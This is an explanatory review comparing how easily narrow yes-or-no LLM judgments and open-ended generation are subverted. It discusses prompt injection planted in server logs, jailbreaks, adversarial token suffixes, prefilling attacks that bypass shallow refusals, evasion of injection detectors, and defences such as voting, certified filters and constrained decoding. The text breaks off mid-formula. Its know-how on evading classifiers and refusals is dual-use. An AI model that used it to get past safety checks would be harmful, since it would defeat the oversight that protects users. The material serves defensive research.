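# Is a narrowly scoped language model judgment harder to subvert than an open-ended one?

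## What makes a model's judgment narrow, and what it means to subvert it

A large language model is a program that reads text and produces more text. Companies build these models into software for open-ended work, such as drafting a report, and for narrow decisions, such as whether a message is spam. Developers often expect the narrow decisions to be safer, because an attacker who can only change a "yes" to a "no" seems to have fewer options than one who can influence a whole page of prose.

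In security monitoring, for example, an analyst may give a model an entry from a server's log, which records requests and login attempts. The analyst may ask for a summary of what happened, or may ask only whether the entry shows an attack and accept no reply except yes or no. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that outsiders choose much of what a log contains, including the web address they request and the username they try. An intruder can therefore leave a message for the model in the record of the break-in, whichever question the analyst asks.

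The summary is open-ended generation, meaning a model call that may return any text. The yes-or-no question is a narrow judgment, meaning a model call whose task, permitted answers or subject the developer restricts in advance. Its output set, the finite list of answers it may return, has two words here. An attacker subverts the judgment by getting the model to return the wrong word. An attacker can subvert the summary in many ways, such as getting the model to omit the attack, play it down, or include a link that the attacker wants the analyst to click.

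### How a verdict comes out of a model

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and picks a token. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process. The process is the same when the question has a yes-or-no answer. The model still gives some probability to every token, and the surrounding software has to extract a verdict.

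The software can let the model write and then search the text for the answer. Or it can look at the probabilities before the model writes anything. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, give a formula for the second method. At the point where the verdict belongs, let Y be the total probability of the set of tokens that count as a yes, and N the total for the set that count as a no. Then

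score for yes = Y / (Y + N).

The result is a score between 0 and 1. Reducing it to "yes" or "no" hides how close the call was.

The formula also ignores every token outside the two sets, so it can return a firm verdict when the model was about to do something else. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 6%, "no" has 2%, and the other 92% lies on words that would begin an explanation. The formula gives 0.75. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) measured how often this happens when small open models must choose the better of two answers and reply with a single character. Three Qwen3 models would have opened with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs, and two other models on under 3%. On 924 such pairs from the Qwen3 models, the forced reading changed its choice 90% of the time when the researchers swapped the order of the answers, compared with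 48% when the model could write first. The forced reading nearly always picked whichever answer came first, so anyone who controlled the order could often control the verdict. In most of the tests, accuracy differed little between the two methods, since the models did little better than chance on those pairs under either one.

Letting the model reason first has its own drawback. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a study of LLM judges (language models that grade, compare or approve text), examined a format in which a reasoning field comes before the verdict field. The model commits to a verdict in its reasoning, and the verdict token only copies it. A yes-or-no judge built this way therefore includes open-ended generation that an attacker can target.

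A developer also cannot assume the score is accurate. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports that when the token probabilities gave answers an average 3% chance of winning a comparison, those answers won 31% of the time.

### Four things that developers narrow

"Narrow" can describe the task, the output set, the subject that is forbidden, or the material the judge may read.

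Narrowing the task means giving the model one job and telling it to decline others. The reply can remain free text. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, tested this with an online game in which players try to get a chatbot to reveal a password. In late 2024 they randomly assigned players to a general assistant, a summariser or a chatbot confined to certain topics. With GPT-4, players solved an average of 1.73 levels against the general assistant, 1.37 against the topic chatbot and 1.28 against the summariser. The two other models used in that period showed the same order. These results are encouraging for narrow tasks, but the summariser also simulated a different kind of attack, one that arrives inside a document, so the task may not explain the whole gap.

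A developer can restrict a model's outputs without narrowing its task. For example, the question "Is this merger a good idea, yes or no?" allows only two answers but doesn't limit what the model must consider when choosing between them.

The breadth of the forbidden subject matters mostly for safety classifiers, which are models or probes that score whether an input, output or conversation is forbidden. One classifier may look only for instructions for making chemical weapons, while another may look for anything harmful.

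Judgments also differ in what the model reads. A model judging a proposed software change can read the code alone or the code with its author's explanation. The explanation supplies evidence, but it also gives the author another place to insert text meant to manipulate the judge. Safety classifiers involve the same choice. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes detection systems that read the user's input, the model's output or both.

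Each of these can vary while the others stay fixed. For example, a spam filter that reads a whole email and replies with one word has few possible outputs, but an attacker can still write much of its input. Evidence about one kind of narrowing is therefore not evidence about another. The password game provides evidence about restricted tasks, but it cannot show that one-word answers are safer or that a classifier for chemical weapons is harder to evade than a general one.

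### Attacks and error rates

In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to produce what its developer forbids. In a prompt injection, someone plants text in material the model reads, and the text makes the model depart from its assigned task. The intruder's message in the log entry is a prompt injection. NIST also counts some attacks by users as "direct" prompt injection. It traces many of these weaknesses to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel.

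Whether an instruction in a document counts as an injection depends on what the user asked for as well as on its wording. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document with a line asking the reader to send a completed report to some address. The line is content if the user wants a summary, but a legitimate command if the user told the model to carry out the document's instructions. A narrow task removes much of this ambiguity, at least for the developer. If the model's only job is to say whether a log entry shows an attack, it should not follow any instruction inside the entry, although it may still do so.

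Studies usually measure subversion by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal as each study defines it. This rate depends heavily on how hard the attacker tries. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs or adjusts using knowledge of the defence or its responses. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for the majority. Two of the defences, which mark off or repeat the trusted instructions in the prompt, let through as little as 1% of a fixed set of attacks but over 95% of the adaptive ones. A low success rate against a fixed list of old attacks is therefore weak evidence that any design, narrow or open-ended, is hard to subvert.

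The attack success rate against a classifier means little without the false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that the classifier wrongly blocks or flags. A classifier blocks or flags inputs that score above a threshold, so lowering the threshold catches more attacks but raises the false positive rate. In *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) ran nine injection detectors on long synthetic documents such as résumés and email threads. Two detectors missed no attacks because they flagged every document, clean or not, and two others flagged nothing.

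### The chance of corruption and the damage it does

An attack success rate measures how often an attacker gets through. It leaves out what the attacker gains. For a single attempt, the two combine as

expected harm = chance of corruption × damage when corruption occurs.

Suppose there are two designs for the log problem. The narrow one answers yes or no, and a "no" moves the entry to a queue that a person checks the next day. Attackers fool it in 20% of attempts, and each success causes a day's delay, say 5 units of harm. The open-ended one writes incident reports and can send email. Attackers fool it in only 5% of attempts, but a success can leak customer data, at 100 units. Over 100 attempts, the narrow design does 20 × 5 = 100 units of harm and the open-ended one does 5 × 100 = 500, so the narrow design does a fifth of the harm even though attackers fool it four times as often.

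The narrow design's advantage comes from what acts on its answer, and it disappears if that changes. If the same wrong "no" automatically switched off an alarm that nobody checks, and did 500 units of harm each time, the narrow design would do 10,000 units of harm at the same error rate.

Security agencies already advise working on both factors. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes language models as "inherently confusable" and recommends reducing both the risk and the impact of an attack. NIST likewise describes designing systems on the assumption that a model malicious actors can reach will produce malicious output. Research mostly measures the first factor. For instance, Pfister and colleagues treat all successful exploits as equally severe, though they note that a real deployment might weigh them.

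### Why success rates from different tasks are hard to compare

Several problems complicate the obvious test of whether narrow judgments are harder to corrupt, which is to compare attack success rates on a yes-or-no task and a free-text task.

A yes-or-no answer is sometimes the one an attacker wants even without an attack. Liu and colleagues report that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, approved 27% of the code changes it reviewed with nothing planted, which is the answer an attacker would want. It approved 27% again under the simplest injection, so the injection's apparent success rate reflected no effect. In their email task, the attacker wants a particular link to appear in the summary, which never happened without an attack.

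Which task looks more vulnerable depends on how one corrects for the baseline. Planted text that posed as a message from someone in authority brought GPT-4o to 89% on code review and 69% on email summaries. Subtracting the baselines leaves 62 points for code review and 69 for email, which reverses the order. But if the attack only ever pushes towards approval, it turned 62 of the 73 code changes that GPT-4o would otherwise have rejected into approvals, or 85%, and code review again looks worse. With 100 documents per task, the gap between 62 and 69 may also be noise. The attack still works on the newer GPT-5.6, where it averaged 61% over the benchmark's four tasks, against a baseline of 8%.

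The definition of a successful attack also varies with the task. Pandey and Bhujang count an attack on classification as successful when the model labels a malicious entry benign. For summaries, they also count an output that omits the attack. One type of attack on summaries succeeded 96% of the time by this broader standard, though it almost never produced an explicit "benign" label (a rate of 0.00). Only the label rate resembles the measure used for classification. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026), by contrast, checks whether the model still performs its original task only when that task is classification, because a summary has no single correct answer to check against.

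A person or program must also decide whether a free-text response counts as a success. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, scored jailbreaks that translate requests into less common languages. When they counted every response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, the success rate was 96.0%. When they used a language model that also checked whether the response was specific and convincing, the rate was 2.7%. For one target model, 31 of 50 responses only translated the request back into English.

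Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the arithmetic for a single try per request. If α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the evaluator recognises, and FPR the share of failures it mistakes for successes, then on average

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Suppose 5% of attacks on a summary succeed, and the evaluator correctly flags 90% of the successful attacks but also wrongly flags 10% of the failed ones. The measured success rate is then 14%, nearly three times the true rate. A yes-or-no verdict with a known right answer can be scored without such an evaluator, so this error can affect only the open-ended side of the comparison.

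The number of attempts also matters. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that an attack with a 1% chance of working per attempt has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 independent attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that reported success rates of 89% for one jailbreak method and 31% for another, but the first method had 392 responses per request to choose from and the second had one.

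*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026), an industrial study, shows several of these problems together. The study planted instructions in the inputs for six kinds of paperwork. The attacks succeeded 59.0% of the time on customs classification and 70.4% on each of the two worst-affected tasks. This gap is weak evidence that narrower tasks are harder to subvert, because the customs task also had the model extract and reformat information from shipping documents, so its set of possible outputs was not small. The study detected success by searching for tell-tale text and did not check whether the models classified correctly when nobody attacked them. The choice of model made far more difference than the choice of task, with average success rates ranging from 10.7% to 89.7% across models.

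## How a single yes-or-no decision is flipped, and how it can be hardened

A model that must answer yes or no ends up comparing two probabilities. Suppose a judge labels messages "harmful" or "harmless", and an attacker wants a harmful message to pass. The margin is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the answer the attacker wants:

margin = ln P(harmful) − ln P(harmless).

The verdict is right when the margin is positive and wrong when it is negative, so the attacker only has to make the margin negative and gains nothing by lowering it further.

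### How far the attacker has to push

With two possible answers, the margin equals the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. If the judge assigns 95% probability to "harmful" and 5% to "harmless", the odds are 19 to 1 and the margin is ln 19, or about 2.9. An attack flips the verdict if it divides the odds by more than 19.

The developer can make this harder by blocking every message that scores above 1% for "harmful", instead of above 50%. The attacker then has to lower the odds to 1 to 99, or log-odds of about −4.6. The total shift in log-odds is about 7.5, which means dividing the odds by 1,881.

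The number of extra false positives depends on the judge. Suppose the log-odds the judge gives harmless messages follow a bell curve centred on −6 (a score of about 0.25%) with a standard deviation of 2.

| Blocking threshold | Shift in log-odds the attacker needs | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.9 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 5.1 | 2.9% |
| 1% | 7.5 | 24% |

Few products would remain viable if they blocked a quarter of their legitimate traffic. A judge that better separated attacks from legitimate messages would block fewer legitimate ones, but attackers also look for text that resembles ordinary traffic. Nasr and colleagues found that many injections that evaded commercial and open-source detectors were not obviously harmful. The detectors could not have flagged them without also flagging many more harmless inputs.

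The margin also doesn't measure how much work an attack takes. Even a required shift of 7.5 offers little protection if a dozen added words can produce it.

### Adversarial examples

More than a decade ago, researchers found that tiny changes to a picture, often invisible to a person, could make an image classifier mislabel it. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. Text classifiers have the same weakness. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) note in *CluCERT* that just swapping words for synonyms can change a language model's prediction. Adversarial changes to text are harder to search for automatically, because a pixel can change by a tiny amount while a word can only change into another word. But someone trying to get past a safety filter doesn't need to make the changes imperceptible to people, as Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Certifying LLM Safety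 against Adversarial Prompting*.

A two-label classifier can be fragile. Kumar and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to label prompts as harmful or safe, and it caught all 120 harmful prompts in their test set. They then attacked it with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a search method that uses the model's internals to choose which tokens to add. Adding 12 tokens reduced the detection rate to zero.

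Newer detectors have also done badly. In 2025, adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues succeeded more than 90% of the time against three injection detectors (Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor) and 71% of the time against a fourth, PIGuard. The attacker saw the detector's confidence score after each attempt, and so could tell whether it was getting closer to evading detection. A developer can remove that guidance by returning only the label, but this is unlikely to be enough by itself. In the same study, human contestants with limited feedback eventually beat every defence they faced, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios.

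### A refusal can be a small decision too

Open-ended generation may be easier to subvert than it seems. An attacker who wants a page of dangerous instructions needs hundreds of tokens to be correct, but whether the model refuses may depend on only the first few.

The evidence for this comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), which studied the Llama 2 and Gemma model families. On 330 harmful requests, the safety-trained versions began more than 96% of their replies with one of a few stock refusal phrases. Their token probabilities differed from those of versions without safety training mostly in the first few tokens of a reply.

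They then tested how much those tokens mattered. The untrained Llama model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests. Forcing it to begin with a refusal phrase reduced the rate to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The safety-trained model produced no harmful replies without an attack, but it produced harmful content 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when given 40.

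A short piece of algebra explains why. For a request x, the probability of a harmful reply is

P(reply | x) = P(first token | x) × P(rest | x, first token).

Safety training can make the product tiny by shrinking only the first factor. If an attacker can force the first token, the attack's success depends only on the second factor, which the training barely changed.

A refusal of this kind is close to a yes-or-no judgment with its own margin, and attackers can exploit this. For Llama 2, researchers used only half of the model to build a classifier that approximated the refusal decision, then aimed their attacks at the classifier. The attack success rate was 70%, compared with 22% when they attacked the whole model directly. For this model, at least, searching for an attack worked better when the target was a binary decision.

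Later work has made refusals less dependent on how a reply begins. Qi and colleagues further trained the Llama model on 256 examples of replies that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. Starting a reply with five harmful tokens then worked 2.8% of the time, down from 42.1%, with little loss in general answer quality. The training helped less against GCG, whose success rate on the same requests fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a training method that, averaged over three models, suppresses harmful text between tokens 20 and 100 of a reply 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method.

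A model's internal state can also reveal that a reply is harmful after the model has started writing it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the special tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn into the middle of harmful replies. The model's internal state at those tokens distinguished harmful replies from harmless ones, and the distinction became clearer as the reply went on. A developer can therefore repeat the decision about whether to refuse throughout a reply.

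### A harmful answer has to be good as well as long

Getting past a refusal does not guarantee a useful answer. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) tested 37 jailbreak methods on 313 forbidden prompts and three models, including GPT-4o. It scored both whether the model answered and how good the answer was. The methods usually scored far lower than in the papers that introduced them, partly because many jailbreaks made the model worse at answering.

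*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) turns this loss into a number:

jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / baseline accuracy,

where the baseline is the same model before anyone trained or instructed it to refuse. If that model answers 80% of questions correctly and the jailbroken one answers 60%, the tax is 25%.

A flipped verdict carries no such tax. A wrong "harmless" is worth the same to the attacker however strange the text that produced it, provided the message still does its job afterwards. (A fraudulent email padded with gibberish may pass the filter and then put off the person who reads it.)

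Long answers also give the defender more chances to stop an attack. Suppose a check catches a harmful segment of text 10% of the time, so a single segment gets through with probability 0.9. If an answer needs 20 such segments and the checks are independent, all of them get through with probability 0.9^20, or about 0.12. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers take advantage of this by checking a reply while the model is still writing it.

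The figure of 0.12 is optimistic, though. If all 20 checks share one blind spot, an answer that falls within it passes every check, and the probability of passing all 20 could be as high as 0.90. Over ten independent attempts, a 12% chance of success per attempt gives about a 73% chance of at least one success.

### Do larger models and more training help?

The fullest study of how size and training affect these decisions is by Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They used six tasks with two possible answers:

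- whether an email is spam
- whether a film review is positive
- which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful
- which of two chatbot conversations is more harmless
- whether two passwords match
- which of two words is longer

The researchers replaced the part of each model that produces words with one that produces a label, so the model could return only one of two answers. They then trained the result on 20,000 examples per task. The Pythia models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts in training. The Qwen2.5 models, which were used for four of the tasks, ranged from 0.5 billion to 14 billion. In a seventh task, chat versions of Qwen2.5 generated text in response to harmful questions from the StrongREJECT set.

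Each attack added a short string to the end of the input. The simplest tried random strings of 10 tokens until one worked. GCG refined a 10-token string step by step, and BEAST built a 25-token string one token at a time, keeping the most promising candidates. The researchers counted only inputs that the model had classified correctly before the attack. On the generative task, they counted questions that the model had first refused and that, according to a GPT-4o judge, it answered under attack.

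Model size alone was an unreliable defence. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million, and on the word-length task, size made no apparent difference. The Qwen2.5 results were similarly mixed.

The attacker's effort had a much steadier effect. Attack success rose smoothly with the computing power spent, and the study fits this with

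log₁₀(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = a × log₁₀(κ) + b,

where ρ is the attack success rate, κ is the computing power, and a and b depend on the model, task and attack. While success is rare, this is close to a power law, with ρ proportional to κ^a. If a were 0.5, for example, an attacker could double a small success rate by spending four times as much.

Adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks against itself, protected models far better than making them larger. In each round, the researchers attacked the current version of the model to produce 200 new examples, added them to a pool, and retrained the model on a mixture of attacked and clean inputs. After five rounds, the attack success rate on several tasks had dropped from above 90% to below 20%, and more rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on clean inputs usually held steady or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more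 total computing power.

Models trained against GCG also resisted BEAST, a weaker attack. When the added string was 90% of the way through the input instead of at the end, larger models kept most of their protection, while some smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the string was at the beginning, no model reliably kept its protection. The task and the two possible answers had not changed, so restricting the output did not prevent this failure.

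Howe and colleagues also compared how much computing power attackers and defenders need. For a given model, doubling the computing power used for adversarial training increased the amount an attacker needed to reach a 2% success rate, but did not double it. The attacker therefore gains if both sides double their computing power. This advantage was smaller for larger models, and the researchers suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues beyond the models they tested.

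The results on the generative task only partly match those on the classification tasks. Larger chat models resisted the attacks more consistently than larger classifiers did, which Howe and colleagues attribute to the chat models' safety training. They did not repeat the adversarial training on the generative task. The study also cannot show whether a label is easier to corrupt than a free-text answer, because the researchers varied the attack strength between tasks to keep success rates away from 0% and 100%.

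Those attack strengths suggest that yes-or-no questions differ widely in how easily their answers can be flipped. The researchers ran GCG for 10 steps on the spam, film review and password tasks, but for only 2 steps on the helpfulness, harmlessness and word-length tasks. No model reached 75% accuracy on helpfulness or harmlessness even without an attack, so many of the correct answers on those tasks probably had small margins. This explains the word-length task less well, since accuracy on it was about 88% or higher.

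### Counting votes

Unlike free text, a fixed set of possible answers lets a developer set a threshold for each answer, take a majority vote among several judges, and sometimes prove that an attack cannot change the result. Two summaries of the same log entry will almost never match word for word, so they have to be reduced to labels before anyone can count a majority or define exactly what it means for the answer to stay the same.

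Take three judges, each of which an attack fools 10% of the time, and let the majority decide. If p is the chance of fooling one judge and the errors are independent, the attack wins with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028.

If three judges each err 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote cuts the error rate to 2.8%. But if whatever fools one judge fools all three, the rate stays at 10% and the extra judges only add cost.

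Real judges fall in between. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes among N judges, each correct with probability q, whose errors have an average correlation of ρ:

variance = q(1 − q)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

The second factor is 1 when the judges are independent, so the variance shrinks towards zero as N grows. If the judges are correlated, the variance never falls below q(1 − q)ρ, and N of them reduce it only as much as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent judges would.

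LLM judges can be so correlated that adding more of them helps little. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine LLM judges, which made them worth 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than three independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 test items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

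Mixing different models helps less than their number suggests. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth 3.51 independent ones, and that differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not explain the shared errors. A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best single model. On multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

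To estimate the effect roughly, suppose the three judges behave as a single judge on 39% of attacks and independently on the rest, which gives a correlation of 0.39. The majority error is then 0.39 × 10% + 0.61 × 2.8%, or about 5.6%, so the vote removes less than half of a single judge's 10% error.

Even this may overstate how well the defence works, because all of these studies measured ordinary mistakes without an attacker. An attacker can search for inputs that fool several judges at once. Kumar and colleagues note that a single adversarial string can work on several language models, and Nasr and colleagues got past combinations of safeguards as well as single ones.

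The developer can also change the voting rule to block a message if any of the three judges flags it. An attack must then fool all three, which happens 0.1% of the time if their errors are independent. The drawback is again more false positives. If each judge independently flags 2% of harmless messages, this rule blocks 5.9% of them, compared with about 0.1% under a majority vote.

### Filters that come with a proof

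Votes and thresholds make an attack less likely to work. A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the answer.

Kumar and colleagues built a filter of this kind called erase-and-check. It applies the strict rule to shortened copies of one prompt, using the same judge each time. In its simplest form, the developer picks a number d, such as 20. The filter checks the whole prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on until it has removed d tokens. It blocks the prompt if the judge flags any of these versions.

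If the judge flags a harmful prompt P by itself, the procedure is guaranteed to also flag P followed by any string of up to d tokens. For example, if the attacker adds 12 tokens, one of the shortened copies is the input without its last 12 tokens. That copy is exactly P, so the judge flags it, whichever tokens the attacker chose and even if the judge fails to flag the full text.

For a judge that sometimes gives different answers to the same prompt, the guarantee holds on average:

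detection rate of erase-and-check on attacked prompts ≥ detection rate of the judge on clean prompts.

So a developer can measure the judge's detection rate on clean harmful prompts and use it as a lower limit on the procedure's detection rate under any attack of this form, including attacks not yet invented. With Llama 2 as the judge, that limit was 92% on 520 harmful prompts. With DistilBERT it was 100% on the 120 test prompts, although GCG had reduced the same kind of classifier's detection rate to zero with 12 tokens. The procedure ensures that one of the texts the classifier reads contains no attack, but it does not make the classifier itself any harder to fool.

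The first drawback is the number of checks. Removing up to 20 tokens from the end takes 21 checks. If the attacker can insert one continuous string anywhere in the text, the procedure has to try every position, which takes about 1,800 checks for a 100-token input. If the attacker can scatter the added tokens, the procedure has to try every combination, which takes about 1.3 billion checks for 6 tokens in a 100-token input. In experiments with scattered tokens, Kumar and colleagues measured an average of 0.32 seconds per prompt for up to 2 tokens and 28 seconds for up to 6, using DistilBERT on one high-end graphics processor.

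Each extra check is also another chance to flag a harmless prompt. When the procedure removed up to 20 tokens from the end, it labelled 97% of safe prompts correctly with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. Llama 2 lost accuracy faster when the procedure checked for insertions anywhere in the prompt. DistilBERT stayed more accurate, probably because its training data included fragments of safe prompts.

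Kumar and colleagues also tested shortcuts. In one, checking a random 30% of the shortened copies caught more than 90% of attacked prompts in under 0.03 seconds. But this shortcut loses the guarantee. The attacks in that test also targeted the classifier alone, so the result doesn't show how well the shortcut would work against an attacker who knew about it.

The guarantee covers only tokens added to a prompt that the judge already classifies as harmful, so it does not apply if an attacker rewrites the request, translates it or presents it as part of a story. It also does not cover attempts to make a safe prompt look harmful. Kumar and colleagues see little reason for users to do this to their own prompts, which is reasonable for a chatbot but less so for a filter that reads other people's text, where someone may want to get a rival's message blocked or overwhelm an analyst with false alarms.

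Smoothing, another family of certificates, can cover words the attacker replaces as well as words they add. The judge labels many randomly altered copies of the input, and the majority label is the final decision. Suppose each copy keeps each word with a probability of 10%, and the judge labels 80% of the copies of a harmful message "harmful". An attacker who replaces three words can affect only the copies that keep at least one of them, about 27% (1 − 0.9³). The vote for "harmful" then falls to 53% at worst, which is still a majority. Replacing four words might overturn it. For this to work, the judge has to recognise a harmful message from about a tenth of its words, which is hard because one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

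*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) applies this approach to a chatbot by reducing its behaviour to two labels, refusal and compliance. The proof covers whether the chatbot refuses, but not what it writes if it complies. Some other guarantees rest on assumptions about the attack. SmoothLLM, an earlier defence, assumes that altering enough characters of an adversarial string always disables it. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) assumes only that this is highly likely. Wang and colleagues say that existing certificates of this kind tend to guarantee less than they could and need many repeated runs of the model. Their method guarantees more with fewer runs by discarding altered copies whose meaning has drifted.

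## What constrained decoding prevents and what it leaves open

A developer can use constrained decoding to guarantee that a judge returns only a permitted answer. The method gives probability zero to every token that would break the permitted format, but it does not guarantee that the answer is right.

### How the mask works

The developer first writes a grammar, a formal description of every permitted output. A grammar can be as large as the syntax of a programming language, or it can contain just the words "benign" and "malicious". Before the model writes each token, the software works out which tokens would leave a text that can still be completed into something the grammar permits. Call this set of tokens A. The software then masks every token outside A by setting its probability to zero, and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. If p(v) is the model's own probability for token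 v, the new probability, as given in *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026), is

q(v) = p(v) / (sum of p(w) over every token w in A) if v is in A, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the model splits "benign" into "ben" and "ign", and "malicious" into "mal" and "icious". If we ignore other ways to split the words, the mask allows only "ben" and "mal" at first. If the model picks "mal", it can only continue with "icious" and then stop, so the first token decides the verdict. *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) defines the mask so that it allows a stop token once the text is complete.

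The choice of labels can affect the model's answer. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) explains that the mask depends only on whether the text so far is valid, so it can distort the probabilities of complete answers. Suppose the labels are "threat" and "no threat". Without a mask, the model would answer "threat" 20% of the time and "no threat" 6% of the time, but it would begin with "no" 60% of the time, mostly to say "no way to tell". Comparing the complete labels favours "threat" by 77% to 23%. With the mask, the model chooses based only on the first word, so it picks "no" 75% of the time and then has to finish with "threat", which makes the answer "no threat". A developer can avoid this by comparing the probabilities of the complete labels.

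Forcing a finished answer into a template differs from constrained decoding. The model writes freely, and a program then searches the reply for a label or uses a second model call to reformat it. The reply may contain neither label or both, so the program needs a rule for those cases. Constrained decoding prevents such replies. Will Kurt of .txt, a company that works on structured generation, describes it in *Say What You Mean* as "running our response parser as a generator".

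Asking for a format is less reliable than enforcing one. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, found that open models produced a valid format 55.7% of the time when the prompt asked for one and 92.2% when a mask also enforced it. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out that a mask does not ensure that the model finishes, which is one possible reason for the remaining failures. Not finishing is hardly a concern when the longest permitted answer is one word.

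### What the restriction rules out

If the model can return only one of two labels, its reply cannot contain a password, a link or a new instruction for another program, even if text in the log entry has taken complete control of the model. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and a choice among 255 options carries about eight. An attacker who can see the answers and trigger many calls might still extract a secret one bit at a time.

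*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses this property to let a model without tools read untrusted text. A program that discards everything except an exact label would contain an attack as well as constrained decoding does, because the protection comes from limiting what can reach the next program.

A structured answer can still be open-ended. Many developers use JSON, a data format made of named fields, and include a field for the model's reasons. Kurt's example allows up to 250 characters in that field. Even if it could hold only lower-case letters and spaces, it could carry about 1,200 bits, enough for a planted instruction. The developer has to either delete the field before another model or a person reads the answer, or treat it as open-ended text.

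### Why the label can still be wrong

The model reads the whole log entry before the mask applies. If each label is a single token, masking divides both probabilities by the same total, so their ratio does not change:

q(benign) / q(malicious) = p(benign) / p(malicious).

Masking widens the gap between the probabilities of "benign" and "malicious" but doesn't change their ratio. The margin is the difference between their logarithms, which depends only on that ratio, so it doesn't change either. Text that made "benign" more likely than "malicious" before masking still does so afterwards.

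Tests without attackers also show that a valid answer can be wrong. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), two models that already produced valid requests to use software tools became no more accurate when a mask enforced the format. For a third, Qwen3-8B, the share of valid requests rose from 84.5% to 100%, but the share of correct ones rose only from 52.0% to 57.5%. The gain in correct requests probably came from ones that had been right but badly formatted.

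*Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on Jev, a judge from TypeSafe AI that writes no text. The developer defines the questions and the possible answers, and Jev returns a probability for each answer. The paper compared Jev with five LLM judges on phishing emails, adding false claims that an earlier security check had cleared the email. The strongest combination of these claims got 29% of the emails that Jev had flagged past it, compared with 33% for GPT-6 Astra, 28% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8–11% for three GLM models. On harmful requests, similar forgeries never got past Jev and got past the LLM judges at most 9% of the time.

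Restricting Jev to a fixed set of answers did not make it reliably harder to fool. Li and colleagues suggest Jev does better at checking a clear rule than at weighing several clues. The phishing figure for Jev comes from only 62 emails. Jev also differs from the other judges in more than its output, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of restricting the answers.

### Forced choices

Like a score that counts only the "yes" and "no" tokens, masking can turn uncertainty into a verdict. Suppose that, without a mask, a model would give 0.90 probability to "cannot tell" or a refusal, 0.06 to "benign" and 0.04 to "malicious". If the grammar allows only the two labels, the probability of "benign" becomes

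0.06 / (0.06 + 0.04) = 0.60.

If a model gives "benign" a probability of 60%, software that samples from the probabilities will return it 60% of the time, and software that always takes the most likely token will return it every time. If the model tends to give "benign" the higher probability when the input is confusing, an intruder may only have to supply confusing input.

The software can detect such cases by recording how much probability the mask removed, which is 0.90 here. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, measured this quantity in small models choosing which tool to use. It strongly predicted how much the constraint hurt, but only above about 0.48. The exact cutoff may not hold for larger models or security decisions.

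A confidence score calculated after masking can miss the problem. For a choice among n options, Jev calculates

confidence = (n × p_max − 1) / (n − 1),

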